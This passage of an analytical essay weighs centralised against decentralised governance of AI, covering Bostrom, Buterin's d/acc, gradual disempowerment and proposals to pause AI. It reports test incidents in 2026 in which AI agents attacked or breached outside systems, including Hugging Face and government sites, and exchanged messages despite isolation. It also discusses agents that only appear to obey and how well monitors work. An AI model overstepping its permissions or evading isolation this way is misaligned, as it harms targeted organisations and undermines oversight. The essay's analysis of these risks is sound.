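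The result depends on assumptions about what people want. If everyone always gives a fixed share of their income to shared causes, coordination won't raise the total given, and under some assumptions spreading wealth more widely even lowers it. The example also assumes that the shared good is worth having, although people can agree on something worthless or cruel.

If a world government collected the taxes, this arrangement would closely resemble the democratic version of Bostrom's singleton. Techno-humanists can accept a body with the power to tax or to ban a dangerous experiment, provided that people outside it have enough power of their own to remove its leaders. The dispute therefore isn't simply about whether there should be one centre of power or many.

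### How concentrated is AI in late 2026?

No country has adopted any of the central plans, but very few companies control the strongest AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026), which few governments could match.

Companies have also begun to withhold some of their models' abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026) that Google had restricted early access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. A private company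 has good reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals, but in restricting access it also decides which hospitals and banks can use the tool to find their own weaknesses.

The main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A school can run one on its own computers without the developer's continued permission. These models are good but not the best. On an index of general ability, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro that month, ahead of two other open models at 45 and 44. The index doesn't show how far behind they are in time, but the Knight First Amendment Institute put the lag at only months. All three open models come from Chinese companies, which fits Barak's complaint that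 America is falling behind in open-weight models.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

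The accord is far weaker than the national project that Aschenbrenner predicted, and it leaves the companies in charge. An auditor could reveal a problem that a company would rather hide, which is useful to techno-humanists as well as centralisers. But if the company ignored the auditor, the accord would give nobody the power to make it stop. The makers of the leading open-weight models didn't sign it.

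## Can a decentralised approach cope with catastrophe and loss of control?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to supervise their own models, but that commitment does not cover people who download open-weight models. If one such person could do enormous damage, techno-humanists would have to explain how a world with many centres of power could stop that person. They also need to explain how such a world would handle AI systems that escape their developers' control, and a slow loss of human influence that nobody intends.

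### One person with a terrible weapon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than wisdom, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

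An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could have closed every physics department, but the students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. It could have tried to confiscate all the glass, but pieces would have remained scattered across the landscape for years.

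His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

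Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the world would still lose eight cities.

Reducing the number of willing attackers would help less than expected, because nobody knows how many a future weapon would require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one attacker to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance of devastation is log₁₀(8,000)/5, or 78%. Halving their number lowers it only to 72%.

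Other black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted to cause destruction. A weapon might give such an advantage to the country that struck first that neither side would dare to wait. Or a profitable activity might do little harm when one person takes it up but ruin everyone when half the world does. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of annual income could tempt that many people. Perfect policing within each country wouldn't solve either problem. He concludes that to be generally able to survive black balls, the world would need strong global governance and, for the weapons that are easiest to make, real-time surveillance of everyone. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such powers, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks the objections are weak.

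Krier leaves it to the state to deal with attackers who have a recipe for ruin, because nobody can bargain with them. He thinks AI agents could help the state respond faster. This makes the state responsible for forbidding the release of a deadly pathogen, but leaves open how much it would have to know about everyone to enforce the ban.

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of each owning a machine that makes it. He recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because people are safer if a vaccine exists before the virus it protects against.

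### Making defence easier than attack

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin turned this principle into a programme. The *offence-defence balance* compares how hard it is to attack someone with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. A cheap lock that takes hours to pick shifts the balance towards defence, and a tool that opens the lock in seconds shifts it back towards offence.

Buterin thinks the balance between attack and defence affects how people govern themselves. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it survive while leaving much power to its cantons. People on the open Eurasian steppe had no such protection. Where defence is easy, people need a powerful protector less, so the "d" in d/acc stands for decentralisation and democracy as well as defence.

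| Field | Threats | Defences that Buterin favours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | War, disaster, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without distant suppliers |
| Biology | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, vaccines that can be made locally |
| Computers | Theft, fraud, surveillance | Secure chips in phones, replacements for passwords, zero-knowledge proofs |
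| Information | Scams and falsehoods | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings before a risky payment |

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A voter could, for instance, prove that she is a citizen without revealing who she is. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds corrections to posts, favouring corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of.

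Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines how the biological defences might work together in 2042. A new virus appears. Pocket devices detect it in the air, buildings already have good filters, and about 60% of people take basic precautions. The epidemic fades within two months because each case leads to fewer than one new case on average.

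None of these measures has to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air prevents 60% of infections, the figure falls to 1.2. If masks and staying at home prevent a quarter of the rest, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, although many people have done nothing. (The figures are invented.)

Buterin's programme is most promising against pandemics, because a disease has to keep spreading. It is least promising against anything like Bostrom's homemade nuclear weapon, which only has to go off once and for which there may be no defence.

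Defence can also concentrate power. In email, according to *My techno-optimism*, the need to block spam has left a few large providers dominant and made it very hard to run an independent service. Defences can also become obsolete. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, describes a joint statement by American security agencies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and a call from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others for a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Thezvi expects AI to crack things in ways nobody has considered. Many of Buterin's defences depend on cryptography, so people would have to keep replacing them.

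### Who would pay for it?

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires d/acc for using markets without treating profit as a reliable guide, but asks how markets would have to change. Safety is often a public good, which protects people whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's own examples illustrate the problem, since two organisations he cites for their pandemic work got their money from an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in 2021.

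Nielsen also doubts that people can easily sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Governments describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine.

He finds d/acc very sensible if there are no recipes for ruin. His main objection is that if one does exist, he thinks only ignorance of it would protect people, and d/acc offers no way to keep them ignorant. It is hard to see what would. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and wanted colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the idea.

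Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said his programme would suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but superintelligence might be only about six years away. In reply, he proposed making people, especially AI users, legally liable for harm. Users would then have a reason to prefer AI that stays responsive to their intentions over AI that runs by itself. He thinks liability will remain effective for longer than rules that target expensive models. A California bill had set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained an advanced model for about $6 million.

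Liability deters people who have something to lose and can pay for the damage they cause. It wouldn't deter Bostrom's 8,000, and nobody could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Buterin also concedes that it wouldn't bind armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

### When agents slip their leash

Ngo fears that a very capable agent might only appear to obey its principal, and this could happen without a malicious person being involved. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He suspects that most adults could eventually talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

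In 2026, agents at two leading laboratories acted on outside systems without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

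These agents were in tests or training, and people found out and intervened, so the incidents don't show that anyone has permanently lost control of an AI. But they count against the hope that many agents will restrain one another. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were supposed to be isolated, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 500 of them didn't join in, but that doesn't show that agents will stop others from attacking.

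Crawford wants several different models to check one another. The differences matter because three monitors that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they were copies with the same blind spot.

Some decentralisers hope that rival superintelligent AIs will balance one another. *My techno-optimism* calls this "polytheistic AI" and doubts that it would last. Ethereum's developers have tried for years to stop any one program from running most of their network, and the largest program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin credits this to deliberate effort and notes that many markets drift towards monopoly. A self-improving AI might also pull ahead before anyone could respond. Nielsen also doubts that the balance would last, because in information industries the winner often takes most of the market.

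Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a more modest proposal, in which agents leave deposits and settle their disputes on a blockchain. This could discipline agents whose owners would lose money, but an escaped agent would have no reason to leave a deposit.

Buterin would rather avoid the contest. He wants developers to build AI as a tool for now, and later to connect it ever more closely to human brains, so that any superintelligence is partly human. His proposal returns to the upgraded humans of Harari's original techno-humanism. Nielsen objects that whoever makes such tools gains power over everyone else, even if the software is open. He gives the example of his web browser, which he could in principle rewrite but uses as given.

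### Losing influence with nobody to blame

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could displace people without attacking anyone. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI can do all this, these institutions will no longer need people and will face much less pressure to treat them well.

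Loss of control could begin in the economy. Suppose an accountancy firm has a person read every tax return its AI prepares. A rival that drops the check can charge less, and most clients choose the cheaper firm. If firms that keep people in charge grow by 3% a year and the others by 10% (both rates are invented), an industry that starts evenly divided will be 79% machine-run after 20 years and 93% after 40. As wages shrink, people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

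Culture could drift in the same way. Customs and beliefs have always needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write news, compose songs and keep people company could spread ideas whether or not people can live well by them.

A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens and needs fewer of them as clerks and soldiers. *My techno-optimism* quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even despots have had limited power. They couldn't watch everyone, and they relied on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. AI could remove both limits by watching everyone and doing the work of those officials and soldiers.

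Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters with little economic power will struggle to win laws that protect human jobs, and they may not ask for such laws if they get their opinions from AI.

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. Every accountant might prefer an industry in which people check the returns, but the first to drop the check gains clients. Bostrom's example of a profitable activity that ruins everyone once half the world takes it up has the same structure. Decentralisation doesn't prevent it, because the competitors are already independent and prices work as Hayek described. D/acc doesn't either, since there is no attacker to defend against. Techno-humanists who rely on competition to protect human agency therefore have more trouble with gradual disempowerment than with terrorists, because they can at least agree to stop a terrorist.

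In a reply to the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this would happen if developers could make each AI do what its user intends at little extra cost. People could then ask their AIs to warn them and protect their interests. That would help with problems people don't notice, but the accountant already knows what is happening and needs his rivals to keep the check too. Krier's agents might negotiate an agreement to keep it, but any firm that stayed out could undercut the rest, so a solution would probably require a law.

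Nielsen offers chess as a counterexample to the claim that less capable humans must lose control. Computers play vastly better than people, and chess is very competitive, yet people still hold the world championship. But chess spectators want to watch people play, and organisers keep computers out, whereas few clients care who prepared their tax return. The example still suggests that people can reserve an activity for themselves if they make and enforce a rule.

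He also thinks people lost some of this control long ago. For example, people who say they must build AI because China will otherwise do it first have already ceded that decision to a system larger than themselves.

### Does fear of extinction lead to central control?

In the Cosmos Institute essay on pessimism and accelerationism, McCord says he thinks a bad calculation draws people who worry about human extinction to central control. He says they multiply a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss. The result is infinite however small the probability, so no countermeasure could be too drastic. He fears this reasoning will lead people to accept a world-state and overlook ordinary harms such as loneliness and propaganda.

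The calculation is as bad as he says. If pausing and not pausing both carry some chance of doom, both are infinitely bad under the formula, which therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay accused McCord of misrepresenting the people he criticised. The reader couldn't remember any writer on AI risk who had made this argument, and pointed out that many of the first people to work on AI safety were techno-utopians. The reader has a good case about the probabilities. *My techno-optimism* cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5–10% on average. Even 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, which would justify considerable caution without any appeal to infinities. The researchers may be badly wrong, but that would have to be argued from evidence.

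McCord has more reason to worry about where fear of catastrophe leads. Bostrom does go from the possibility of catastrophe to a case for worldwide surveillance, though his argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes and he leaves the final judgment open. Ngo and Buterin also take the danger of extinction seriously, but they have drawn a different conclusion and distrust concentrated power about as much as McCord does.

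### Should techno-humanists want AI to slow down?

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since announced that it allows at least some form of this outside evaluation, and Amodei has published a second essay listing five things he wants AI legislation to include.

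The evaluators should appeal to most techno-humanists because they would add independent observers who could see a model before its release. Coordinating the pace is harder to reconcile with decentralisation. If a few leading companies agree on how fast to go, they also gain a say over how fast everyone else may catch up. Hoffman's objection that rivals won't hold to a pause applies here too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

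Much of the argument about pacing concerns whether AI will soon improve itself so fast that people can't keep up. Noah Smith summarises the dispute in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research, and that each further advance takes more resources than the last. METR, by contrast, guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check the company data behind the estimate. Smith doubts that this is the right debate. Techno-humanists have reason to agree, because AI agents have already broken into outside systems, and gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

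Buterin has changed his mind the most. In *My techno-optimism*, he was very uneasy about slowing technology down. But he ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one body monopolise it, and the majority chose delay every time. Nielsen points out that this is unsurprising, since Buterin's followers tend to dislike central control.

By 2025, Buterin had a specific way to pause AI in mind, in case liability proved too weak. Windows Central quotes his aim of being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Bitcoinist explains that the most powerful machines would contain special chips that needed weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. This would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's surveillance, because the bodies would control machines without watching people. If one set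 of signatures covered every machine, the bodies also couldn't favour one company over another, but they could still stop these machines worldwide by withholding their signatures. Coinlive reports one critic's objection that such a pause would never work without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

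Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that on 8 November Buterin went further and backed building giant data centres more slowly. He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He wants the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also expects each year of AI slowdown to delay scientific research by much less than a year, since many other things hold research back.

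To illustrate how the first part could work, suppose better algorithms triple what each chip can do every year, and companies also triple their supply of chips. Capability then grows ninefold each year, or 81-fold in two years. With a freeze on new chips, it grows only threefold each year and takes four years to reach the same point. The delay grows with the length of the freeze, and on these figures ten years of progress would take twenty. A freeze could also slow progress on algorithms, because researchers use chips to test new ones.

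Buterin's third point matters most, because a short delay also gives defenders little time. If delaying AI by a year sets medicine back only a few months, people gain more in safety than they lose in cures. The premise is empirical, and it becomes less plausible as AI does more of the research.

McCord opposes a general pause, but he also wants to "preserve our ability to learn as we go", and slower growth in computing power would give people longer to learn from each model before the next arrives. He could consistently support a slowdown that many separate bodies chose and could reverse. Something like this has begun in the United States. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits on building, according to Frances. Local votes are a highly decentralised way to slow construction, but a company rejected by one county can build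 in the next.
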